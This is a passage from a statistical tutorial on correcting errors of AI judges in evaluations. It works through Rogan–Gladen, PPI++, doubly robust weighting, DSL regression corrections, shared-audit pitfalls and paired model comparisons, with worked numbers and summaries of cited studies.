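| PPI++ | 10% + 0.47 × 8 points | 13.8% |
| PPI | 10% + 8 points | 18% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% + 8 points / 0.80 | 20% |

The true failure rate rose by 10 points, but the judge's rate rose by only 8, because an imperfect judge multiplies every change by J. Dividing by J recovers the full change, while PPI recovers only 80% of it and PPI++ about 38%.

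Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with a true rate of 50% in the new data and between 25% and 75% in the audit. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. With their J of 0.6, PPI's estimate is off by 10 percentage points at either end.

The two results are compatible. Rogan–Gladen uses the gold labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of audited responses that were failures. Ignoring that share loses precision if the audit is a random sample of the data, but the share is misleading if the audit comes from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues assume a random audit and leave distribution shift to future work. In their plain-language summary, they claim only that the PPI approach is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

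Rogan–Gladen is robust only if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose model B's failure rate has stayed at 20% since the old audit, but its responses have grown longer and the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge now marks 26% of responses as failures. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to (0.26 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 24.7%, and PPI corrects it to 24%. Both remove only a small part of the error, though the result looks corrected. A researcher takes the same risk by reusing one model's audit for another.

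Stable error rates are most plausible when the judge, its prompt and the kind of response stay the same and only the proportion of bad responses changes, as when a filter removes half of the bad responses at random. Real changes rarely meet these conditions. If a model fails more often because its users have started asking harder questions, the new failures may be subtler, and the judge will then miss more of them. If a new version of the model has eliminated the blatant failures, both the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity will fall. Updating the judge model also makes the old audit useless, even if the prompt is the same.

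Chen and colleagues' Arena data suggest how much a judge's error rates can vary between model pairs. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it faced Qwen3-235B. Each estimate is based on only about 25 comparisons, so part of the gap may be chance, but it would be unsafe to assume that the two specificities are equal.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and type of prompt can affect a judge. They suggest estimating its error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group, and averaging the corrected results, weighted by each group's share of the new data. This helps if the researcher has identified the right groups and has enough labels for each.

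PPI's assumption is easier to defend because the researcher can make it true. Anyone who has a finished set of 10,000 responses can draw 300 of them at random to audit, and PPI is then valid however the judge errs. Rogan–Gladen is also valid with such a sample, but it is less precise. So for a finished data set, I see no good argument against a fresh random audit and PPI++.

When new data keeps arriving but fresh labels come slowly, Rogan–Gladen can correct the rate between audits, provided someone occasionally relabels a small random batch to check that the grader's error rates haven't changed.

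### When the raters or responses don't match deployment

Sometimes a random audit is impossible. A company may want to know how the older patients who use its health chatbot would rate it, but have ratings only from younger crowdworkers. Raters may also skip the most disturbing responses, so the responses they do rate are no longer a random sample.

If the researcher chose the uneven sampling, for instance by reading every flagged response, the selection probabilities are known. PPI then needs only an average of the errors that uses the same weights as an audit of rare failures. The harder case is where nobody knows the probabilities. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, deal with it by estimating two things: a model that predicts the human rating, and a set of weights that make the audit resemble deployment. They combine them as follows:

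estimate = average predicted rating in deployment + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) in the audit

The weight is the frequency of that kind of response and rater in deployment divided by its frequency in the audit, then divided by the chance that such a rater finishes the rating.

Suppose half of model B's responses are long, but only a fifth of the audited ones are. The judge overstates the failure rate by 2 points for short responses and 10 points for long ones, an average of 6 points over the full set. In the audit, the average error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 points, so ordinary PPI estimates a failure rate of 22.4%. Weighting the audited long responses by 0.5/0.2 (2.5) and the short ones by 0.5/0.8 (0.625) gives the correct average error of 6 points and the correct failure rate of 20%.

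A good prediction model would also have given this answer. If it predicts the right failure rate for short and for long responses, the differences between human and predicted ratings average zero in each group, so even badly wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The method is called *doubly robust* because either the prediction model or the weights can make up for errors in the other. The bias depends on the product of their errors, so it can be small when both are fairly good.

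Guerdan and colleagues prompt the AI judge to answer as a rater with a given age, education or background, and use this "persona" rating as one input to the prediction model. Poor persona ratings make the predictions less accurate, but they don't bias the result if the weights are good.

They tested the method on three data sets in which the raters and responses differed from those in deployment and some ratings were missing. The first data set was fully simulated, the second used GPT-5 to supply the "human" ratings, and only the third had ratings from real people. On average, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value 3%, 0% and 1% of the time, and the doubly robust intervals contained it 100%, 93% and 86% of the time. Even the doubly robust intervals therefore fell short of 95% on the third data set, which was the most realistic test.

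The reliability of the intervals depends heavily on how the researcher estimates the weights. The traditional approach fits one model for the difference between audit and deployment and another for the chance of finishing a rating, then divides one by the other. With text, small errors in the divisor can produce huge weights. On the third data set, intervals built this way contained the true value only 32% of the time, compared with 86% for a version that estimates the ratio directly.

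The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, give the same response the same rating in the audit as in deployment. If the health chatbot's patients judge its advice more harshly because they are ill, and nobody recorded the raters' health, neither the weights nor the predictions can correct for the difference. Only ratings from the patients would reveal the problem.

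## Correcting a regression

A researcher who wants only the gap between two failure rates can correct each rate and subtract. In many studies, researchers want to know more, such as the gap between A and B at equal response length, or how failures change with prompt difficulty. They need a regression to estimate these.

The right correction depends on whether the judge's label is the outcome or a predictor in the regression. It also depends on whether the researcher drew the audit items with known probabilities. If so, the random draw is enough to justify the correction. If not, the researcher has to make assumptions about how the judge errs and how the audited items were chosen.

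### Adjusting the outcome

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced *design-based supervised learning* (DSL). In its simplest form, it gives every response an adjusted label:

adjusted label = judge + (audited / probability) × (gold − judge)

Here "audited" is 1 if people labelled the response and 0 otherwise, and "probability" is the response's chance of being audited. The researcher then runs the regression on all the responses, with the adjusted label as the outcome.

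In the running example, suppose people label a random 300 of each model's 10,000 responses. The probability is 0.03, so each mistake found in the audit counts 33.3 times:

| Response | Judge | Gold | Adjusted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited | 0 or 1 | unknown | same as the judge's |
| Audited, judge right | 0 or 1 | same as the judge's | same as the judge's |
| Audited, false alarm | 1 | 0 | −32.3 |
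| Audited, miss | 0 | 1 | 33.3 |

An adjusted label of −32.3 is meaningless for a single response, but the regression uses only averages. Suppose the audit of A finds 12 false alarms and 6 misses, an average error of +0.02, and the audit of B finds 24 false alarms and 6 misses, an average error of +0.06. The adjusted labels then add up to 2,200 − 6 × 33.3 = 2,000 for A and 2,600 − 18 × 33.3 = 2,000 for B, so both average 0.20. In a regression of "unsupported claim" on a variable that is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, the slope falls from 0.04 to 0.00.

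The naive slope has a standard error of 0.006. The corrected slope is less certain, because it also depends on the average error in each audit. The judge's error has a variance of 0.0596 for A and 0.0964 for B, so the corrected standard error is:

√(0.006² + 0.0596/300 + 0.0964/300) = 0.024

The 95% interval runs from −4.6 to 4.6 points, while the naive interval ran from 2.8 to 5.2. The researcher can no longer report that B is worse, but can't rule out a real gap of 4 points. With the 600 human labels alone, the standard error would be 0.033.

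For a regression with more predictors, the researcher needs *robust* standard errors. The usual ones assume that the outcome varies equally around the regression line for every response, but the adjusted labels vary more where the judge errs more. If several responces come from the same prompt, the researcher should also cluster the standard errors by prompt, because those responses aren't independent.

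### Why a bad judge doesn't bias the slope

Over many random audits, the factor (audited / probability) is 33.3 in 3% of draws and 0 in the rest, so its average is 1. The average adjusted label is therefore judge + (gold − judge), which is the gold label. A least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so the corrected slope equals, on average, the slope that gold labels would have given. As with PPI for a rate, this is true whatever errors the judge makes.

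The same adjusted label works in a logistic regression, because the equations that define its coefficients are also linear in the outcome. But ordinary logistic regression software will reject an outcome of −32.3, so the correction requires a dedicated package.

A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge graded each response by coin flip, the simple formula would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 5.3 points, compared with 3.3 using the human labels alone.

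The "supervised learning" in DSL deals with this. The researcher trains a model on the audit to predict the gold label from the judge's label and the other variables, then uses its predictions in the formula in place of the judge's labels. In the running example, the simplest such model predicts each response's probability of failure from the audit's failure rates. Among flagged responses, 82% of A's and 68% of B's were failures, compared with about 3% of passed responses for both A and B. Using these predictions moves the slope slightly, to −0.003, and lowers the standard error to 0.021. If the judge labeled responses at random, the prediction would be about 20% for every response, and the standard error would return to about 0.033. If the judge got every label wrong, the trained model would reverse the labels, and its predictions would be as accurate as with a perfect judge.

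The prediction for a response must not come from a model trained on that response's own gold label. A flexible model could memorise all 600 human labels. Its errors in the audit would then be zero, the correction would vanish, and the standard error would be far too small. *Cross-fitting* prevents this:

1. Split all the responses at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and train the model on the audited responses in the other four.
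3. Use that model to predict the gold label of every response in the part set aside, audited or not.
4. Repeat for each part, then compute the adjusted labels and run the regression once on the full data.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues tested DSL on 18 data sets. It gave valid confidence intervals, and its typical error was comparable to that of methods that aim only at accurate prediction and don't guarantee valid intervals.

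DSL also works when some responses were more likely to be audited than others, provided the researcher recorded each response's probability of selection. In the rare-failure audit described earlier, people read every flagged response and 500 of the 9,756 that the judge passed. A failure found among those 500 gets an adjusted label of 19.5, and a false alarm gets 0. The formula can't correct for responses that had no chance of selection, such as the passed responses when people read only the flagged ones.

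### When the judge's label is a predictor

In the earlier satisfaction example, suppose users' satisfaction with model A averages 70 out of 100 for sound responses and 60 for those with unsupported claims. Unsupported claims then lower satisfaction by 10 points, but the judge's labels give a slope of −7.9. Using the adjusted label as the predictor gives a slope of about −0.8, which is much worse than making no correction.

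The slope is the covariance of the label and satisfaction divided by the variance of the label. On average, the adjusted label is correct, and so is its covariance with satisfaction. But its variance is far too large, about 2.1 compared with 0.16 for the gold label, because a few responses have values like −32.3 and 33.3.

DSL therefore corrects each quantity that goes into the slope instead of the label itself. If the audit matches the judge's true error rates, the calculation is:

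| Average over all responses | With judge labels | Correction from the audit | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Label squared | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Label × satisfaction | 13.6 | −1.6 | 12.0 |

Average satisfaction is 68, which needs no correction because users reported it themselves. The covariance is 12.0 − 0.20 × 68 = −1.6 and the variance is 0.20 − 0.20² = 0.16, so the slope is −1.6 / 0.16 = −10.

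*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) gives the general rule. The coefficients of most regressions solve a set of equations to which each response contributes a term. DSL computes this term with the predicted label for every response. For audited responses, it also computes the term with the gold label, subtracts the predicted-label term, divides the result by the probability of selection, and adds it to the predicted-label term. When the judged variable is the outcome of a linear or logistic regression, this is equivalent to using the adjusted label as the outcome.

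They tried it on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials. A logistic regression estimated how accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing was related to whether lower officials passed a complaint up the hierarchy. With expert labels on every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04. Labels from three language models with similar F1 scores gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. DSL, with 500 expert labels, gave −1.28. Over 500 resamples of the data, the naive 95% intervals contained the expert result between 15% and 57% of the time, depending on the model, while the DSL intervals contained it 98% of the time. The DSL estimate in the main analysis still differs from the expert result by 0.24, and 500 labels are more than a third of this data set, so the example is better evidence that the intervals are reliable than that DSL saves human work.

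### Prediction-powered inference for coefficients

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a coefficient much as it corrects an average. The version that is easiest to follow runs the same regression three times:

corrected slope = slope from judge labels in the full set + (slope from gold labels in the audit − slope from judge labels in the audit)

In the audits above, the gold failure rates were 20% for A and 19% for B, which gives a slope of −0.01. The judge flagged 22% and 25% of the same responses, which gives a slope of 0.03. The corrected slope is 0.04 + (−0.01 − 0.03) = 0.00, the same as with the adjusted labels.

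*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls this estimator Predict-Then-Debias and traces it to work by Yi-Hau Chen and Hung Chen in 2000. The paper's version leaves the audited items out of the first regression, which makes little difference when the audit is small. The estimator works for a judged outcome, a judged predictor or both, because all three regressions are ordinary ones.

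The original PPI and PPI++ correct the *loss*, the measure of misfit that a regression minimises. When the judge's label is a predictor, the corrected loss may have no minimum. Suppose we audit 300 responses from the model that fails 1% of the time, which the judge puts at 5.85%. In about one such audit in five, chance produces so many false alarms that the corrected share of failures is negative. The label's corrected variance is then negative too, so the loss curves downward and has no lowest point. DSL has the same problem if it uses the raw judge label for such a rare predictor. Comparing whole regressions avoids a negative variance, but no method can estimate the slope precisely from an audit with about three failures.

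Kluger and colleagues compute the interval with the *bootstrap*. The computer draws a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and repeats the three regressions. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the corrected slopes. This method needs no new formula for each kind of regression, and it has versions for weighted, stratified and clustered audits. As in PPI++, a weight on the judge's contribution keeps a poor judge from making the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone, at least in large samples.

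In one test, they predicted house prices from income, road density and the brightness of lights at night, with the last two estimated from daytime satellite images. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times on samples of 40,000 places, of which 1,500 had accurate measurements. The naive coefficient for night lights was consistently too high. The coefficient from the 1,500 accurate records alone was right on average, but it varied so much that it was sometimes further off than the naive one. The corrected coefficient was also about right on average, and it varied less.

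In a linear regression with a judged outcome, DSL gives the same slope as plain PPI if the audit is uniform and the raw judge label is used as the prediction. DSL adds a prediction learned from the audit and built-in support for unequal audit probabilities. Egami and Shin show that it can also use a PPI++ weight. For a researcher with a uniform random audit, the choice between PPI and DSL depends mainly on which software supports the planned regression.

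### Modelling the judge's errors

An older family of methods fits a statistical model of the judge's errors together with the regression. From this family, TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend *maximum likelihood adjustment*, which repaired both of their toxicity regressions. Its error model gives the probability of each judge label given the gold label and, if necessary, the other variables. For an audited response, both labels are known. For any other response, the chance of a flag comes from the earlier formula for the judged rate, with θ as the failure rate that the regression implies for that response. The method then finds the coefficients and error rates that make all the observed labels most probable. If the judge's label is a predictor, the method also needs a model of how common the true label is.

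The result depends on the error model. If the model has a separate sensitivity and specificity for A and for B, the running example gives about the same slope and standard error as DSL with learned predictions. If it wrongly assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the estimated gap is between 4 and 5 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. This "corrected" estimate is no better than the naive one, and its narrower interval comes entirely from the false assumption.

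TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- **Multiple imputation** treats the missing gold labels as missing data. It fills them in at random from a predictive model, many times over, runs the regression on each completed data set and pools the results.
- **Moment-based calibration**, by Christian Fong and Matthew Tyler, uses the audit to predict the gold label from the judge's label and the other predictors. It then combines a regression on the predictions with one on the gold labels. It works only for judged predictors, and it assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the outcome once the gold label is known.
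- **Pseudo-likelihood** plugs in error rates from a validation table. It doesn't need the audit data themselves, but it ignores both uneven error and the uncertainty in those rates.

Their simulated data sets had 1,000 to 10,000 items, of which 100 to 400 had human labels, and the classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate. The table shows which methods approached the true coefficient as the data grew:

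| Method | Predictor, even error | Predictor, uneven error | Outcome, even error | Outcome, uneven error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Moment-based calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Pseudo-likelihood | No | No | No | No |

The paper's overview describes multiple imputation as able to handle evenly distributed errors in an outcome, but in the simulation its estimate stayed biased regardless of the number of human labels. With uneven errors in a predictor and few human labels, moment-based calibration did nearly as badly as no correction. Maximum likelihood adjustment gave inaccurate intervals for a judged outcome in small audits. When the errors in the outcome were uneven, it did much better than human labels alone only in large data sets.

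Regressions that used only human labels gave correct estimates on average in all four settings. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise running that regression first, since its result may already be clear enough. They also advise comparing two corrections and publishing the uncorrected estimate next to the corrected one.

The simulations didn't include DSL or PPI, and they gave maximum likelihood adjustment an error model of the right form. DSL and PPI are safer for anyone who can draw a random audit. Maximum likelihood adjustment is more useful when the labels already exist and nobody recorded how the items were chosen, but it assumes that their selection depended only on variables in the model. If people tended to label responses that looked suspicious to them, for reasons not captured by those variables, its estimates will still be biased.

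### What economists ask of model labels

Ludwig and colleagues take the design-based side of this argument. They think no one can credibly model a language model's errors, because language models are too complex, change too quickly and are trained on undisclosed data. They therefore treat the language model as a black box and ask what a researcher needs for a valid result regardless of how it works. The answer depends on whether the task is estimation or prediction.

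In an estimation problem, the label stands for a concept in the text, such as the policy topic of a bill, and the researcher wants to relate it to something else, such as the sponsor's party. Nearly all AI-graded studies are of this kind. The researcher must be able to name a measurement procedure, usually careful reading by an expert, whose results would be accepted as correct if it were practical to apply to every text. The researcher also needs a validation sample labelled by that procedure to correct the regression. In the applications tested, the corrected estimates were often more precise than estimates from the validation sample alone. High scores on public benchmarks can't replace the sample, because a model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar.

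In a prediction problem, the researcher uses a text to forecast an outcome, such as a company's share price from a headline. This requires *no training leakage*, meaning that the texts used to test the forecasts weren't in the model's training data. A model trained on last year's financial news may be reproducing the price from that data instead of predicting it. One remedy is to use a model with fixed, published weights and test it only on texts that appeared after its release.

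Leakage is less of a threat to a corrected estimate. A judge may have been trained on the gold labels of a public data set and so grade that data unusually accurately. A random audit of the same data will contain the memorised items in about the same proportion, so the correction will still be valid. But it will fail if the researcher measures the judge's errors on the public data and applies them to new responses.

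### Keeping the judge's probabilities

Most studies save only the judge's top label, so an output with a 55% probability of failure gets the same flag as one with a 99% probability. Suppose the judge assigned a high probability to 1,500 of its 2,600 failure flags for model B, and 90% of those flags were correct, compared with only 41% of the other 1,100. A correction that treats the two groups separately would estimate B's failure rate with a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.6, using the same 300 human labels.

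In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested the idea on three data sets: news sentences labelled as fact or opinion, online comments labelled for hate speech, and reports of protests labelled by type. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for each category and took the top label from the same answer, so the probabilities and labels differed only in how much information they contained. They regressed the labels on variables such as the news outlet's political leaning or the platform, using 300 to 500 human judgments per data set, and redrew the sample of human labels 2,000 times.

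With a correction, using the probabilities instead of the top labels reduced the typical error in all nine combinations of model and data set, compared with only five without a correction. The reduction was between 3% and 21% under plain PPI and between 0.6% and 4% under DSL. It was smaller under DSL because DSL's learned prediction already corrects some of the top label's errors. Average coverage stayed between 93% and 95%.

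DSL with probabilities matched the precision of DSL with top labels using about 6% to 12% fewer human labels on the news sentences and 7% to 11% fewer on the protests. On the hate-speech comments, the reduction at the smallest audit shown was between zero and about 6%, depending on the model. These reductions are modest, but recording the probabilities takes almost no extra effort. The probabilities don't need to be well calibrated. If labels given a 90% probability are right only 70% of the time, the probabilities are still informative as long as those labels are right more often than labels given 60%. Wang and Li turned off the models' extended reasoning and asked for no explanation, so probabilities from a judge that reasons at length before grading may be more or less useful.

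In the same tables, plain PPI with top labels had a larger typical error than human labels alone on the comments and the protests, for all three models. DSL did better than human labels alone in every case. This is a strong reason to use a learned prediction, or at least a PPI++ weight, rather than the raw label.

On the protest data, correction moved the regressions further from the human answer for all three models, because the small audit added noise that was larger than the bias. On the news sentences, however, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities had a typical error of 16.8 points, and DSL reduced it to 11.3.

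### Software

Free packages cover all the main methods, and most of them are for the R statistical language:

| Package | Language | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dsl | R | DSL | Judged outcomes and predictors; linear, logistic and fixed-effects regression; unequal audit probabilities; clustered standard errors |
| ppi_py | Python | PPI and PPI++ | Averages and quantiles; linear and logistic regression with a judged outcome |
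| misclassificationmodels | R | Maximum likelihood adjustment | Judged outcomes and predictors in common regression models; still experimental |
| predictionError | R | Moment-based calibration | Judged predictors in linear regression |
| Amelia | R | Multiple imputation | Missing data in general, not designed for judge errors |

In dsl, the user supplies the regression formula, the name of the judged variable, the judge's labels and each item's audit probability. The package does the cross-fitting and repeats it with several random splits, so that the result doesn't depend on a single split. It can't check the audit probabilities. If someone labelled the first 300 rows of the file and entered 0.03 for every response, the package would run without a warning and return a meaningless standard error.

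## Comparing and ranking models

Most AI-graded studies conclude that one model fails less often than another, or that a new prompt works better than the old one. Making these comparisons is harder than estimating a single failure rate, because the judge may err differently on each model and the true difference is often small.

Score gaps between top models can be small. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) found that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. That benchmark doesn't use an AI judge, but many AI-graded comparisons are as close. A one-point grading error that remains after correction hardly matters for a failure rate of 20%, but it is larger than a gap of 0.8 points.

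Comparisons can also be more reliable than rates when the judge makes the same errors on everything being compared. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, regraded every configuration with a second judge. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference the study had tested stayed significant and kept its direction. Compressed versions of a model probably write in similar ways, which would help the judge's errors cancel, but two models from different companies may write less alike.

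### Reusing one model's audit

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to audit the judge on model A and use the same sensitivity and specificity to correct model B. In the running example, this makes the comparison worse:

| Correction | Model A | Model B | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
| Both with A's error rates | 20% | 24.7% | 4.7 points |
| Both with B's error rates | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
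| Each with its own | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

If both models get the same specificity and the same J, the specificity in the Rogan–Gladen formula cancels out of the gap:

corrected gap = (judged rate of B − judged rate of A) / J

A shared audit therefore only enlarges the naive gap. It can't change the gap's sign (as long as J is positive) or reduce a false gap to zero. It also enlarges the standard error, so a significant false finding usually stays significant. With 300 of A's responses audited, the 95% interval for the false gap would run from about 3.2 to 6.2 points.

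The size of the mistake depends on how many extra flags B gets because the judge treats it differently from A:

extra flags = θ(B) × [sensitivity(B) − sensitivity(A)] + [1 − θ(B)] × [specificity(A) − specificity(B)]

error in B's corrected rate = extra flags / J(A)

Here θ(B) is B's true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity is the same for both models, but its specificity is 5 points lower for B, so it wrongly flags an extra 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of B's responses. Dividing by J, which is 0.85, gives the 4.7-point error. The correction divides by J because an imperfect judge shrinks real differences by that factor, but the division also enlarges differences caused by the judge's errors. If J were 0.4, the same 4 points would become 10.

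Switching to PPI++ doesn't solve this problem. Fiedler shows that if the audited outputs come from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only if the judge has the same error rates for both models and its labels get a weight of 1/J. With that weight, PPI++ reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### A test against an answer key

Fiedler tried shared and separate audits on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true gap. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the audit and the rest as the test.

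The shared audit used the key only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model with existing labels and Gemma 3 a newcomer with none. PPI++ had the same number of labels, split between the two models. Rogan–Gladen with separate audits had twice as many. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
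|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) |
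| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but both judges made it look much worse than Qwen. They accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared audit then enlarged this false gap, as the formula predicts. With Mistral Large as the judge, J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, and dividing the gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33.

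PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the gap by about 9 points, and its interval for Mistral Large excludes the true gap. Doubling the labels narrowed the intervals without moving the estimates much, so the intervals for both judges then excluded the true gap. The most likely cause of the overestimate is an unlucky split in which Gemma 3 did unusually well on the audited questions. PPI++ relies mostly on those questions when a judge is poor, so the estimates for both judges would be too high by a similar amount, as they were.

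In maths the models were practically tied, but the raw labels and the shared audit still showed a significant lead for Qwen with both judges. The methods with separate audits showed no significant difference.

Biology is a harsh test because J for Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. The design also counts it as a judge error when the judge rejects a correct letter reached through poor reasoning, so a rubric that matched the gold labels more closely should give a higher J. But the shared audit also failed in maths, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67.

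### The difference in J

Fiedler proposes comparing the two models' J before sharing an audit between them. The comparison is a clear warning against sharing in biology, where J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen with one judge and 0.35 lower with the other, and neither interval came near zero. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing an audit between models with J values of 0.3 and 0.6 was worse than not correcting.

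Passing this check is not enough to justify sharing. In maths, the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The running example would usually pass too, even though J is 0.85 for A and 0.80 for B, because with 400 gold labels per model the interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.15.

More labels wouldn't always help, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, and opposite differences between models can cancel. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for model A, and 0.95 and 0.90 for model B. J is 0.85 for both. If both models truly fail 20% of the time, the judge flags 22% of A's responses and 27% of B's. Correcting both rates with a shared audit would widen this false gap from 5 points to 5.9.

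Similarly, on MMLU-Pro's engineering questions, Mistral Large accepted more of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's, and also more of its wrong answers. These differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The true gap was 1.2 points, but the estimate from the shared audit was 20.8. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better than comparing J.

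A correct naive gap isn't good evidence that the judge is reliable, either. On the law questions, Mistral Large put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The gap was correct by luck, because the two errors were almost equal.

For a finished comparison, splitting the available labels between the models is safest. Sharing labels across models makes more sense in a long series of evaluations where earlier audits have shown that the judge grades the models alike, and then only when the gap between models is much larger than any plausible difference in how the judge grades them.

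### A real improvement that the judge hid

Uneven error can also hide a real difference. In Arawjo's synthetic example, an instruction to write plainly makes feedback on 60 practice job interviews better but shorter. The true gain is 1.5 points out of 25, but the simulated judge adds 1.3 points for each standard deviation of length, which favors the longer feedback written without the instruction.

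The judge's raw scores showed a difference of −0.08 points (interval −1.15 to 0.98), so a developer relying on them would probably have dropped the rules. Correcting those scores with blind human grades of 15 responses per version showed a gain of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Subtracting the same average error from both versions would have left the difference at −0.08, so this result depends on measuring the judge's error separately for each version.

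Over 60 random repetitions, the average gain was 0.24 points before correction and 1.46 after. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the repetitions. With only 15 labels per version, you can easily miss a real improvement even when the estimate is right on average.

### Using the same prompts for every model

Some prompts are hard for every model. If A and B answer different prompts, B may look worse because it got harder ones. Giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one removes much of this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt:

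SE of the gap = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)]

If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores halves the variance of the difference between their averages. Pairing needs no extra data when the models have already answered the same prompts, so Miller recommends it whenever practical. Generating several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how to measure how much of the noise comes from the answers and how much from the choice of questions.

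With an AI judge, the audit has to be paired as well, meaning that people label both models' responses to the same prompts. Suppose they do this for 300 prompts in the running example. If the judge's labels for A and B on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, and its errors do too, pairing reduces the standard error of the corrected gap from 2.4 points to 2.0. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 135 more human labels per model.

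Related prompts need *clustered* standard errors, because ten questions about one passage, or one question in ten languages, provide less information than ten unrelated questions. The formula adds up each group's deviations from the average difference, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. When Miller applied clustering to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

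For two models, the whole procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same prompts with the same settings, and grade all the responses with the same judge and grading prompt. Settings matter, because Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that computing resources alone moved scores on one coding benchmark by 6 points.
2. Draw prompts at random for the audit and have people label both responses to each, without seeing the model's name or the judge's label.
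3. Compute the adjusted label for every response, as in a regression with a judged outcome, and subtract A's from B's on each prompt.
4. Average these differences, and compute the standard error from their spread, clustered if the prompts are related.

These standard errors rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Its adequacy also depends on the size of the audit, since most of the uncertainty in a corrected gap comes from the human-labelled prompts.

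### When there are many models

Eight models or prompts give 28 pairs, and at the usual 0.05 threshold some pairs will probably look different by chance even if all eight are equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value below 0.05/28, or 0.0018. Holm's version is more likely to detect real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Comparisons between models that answered the same prompts overlap heavily, and Arawjo recommends methods that make better use of this overlap, such as Shaffer's procedure, or Romano and Wolf's when there are at least 30 items.

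Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets and scored them against known answers, without an AI judge. With 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest bar on a chart was not the best one 43% of the time. Bootstrap intervals for the 28 pairwise differences, even when widened for the number of comparisons, missed at least one true difference in about 90% of samples. The intervals from evalstats missed one in only 0.6% of samples, but they were so wide that they almost never showed a difference between any two prompts. With 80 tickets, they ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

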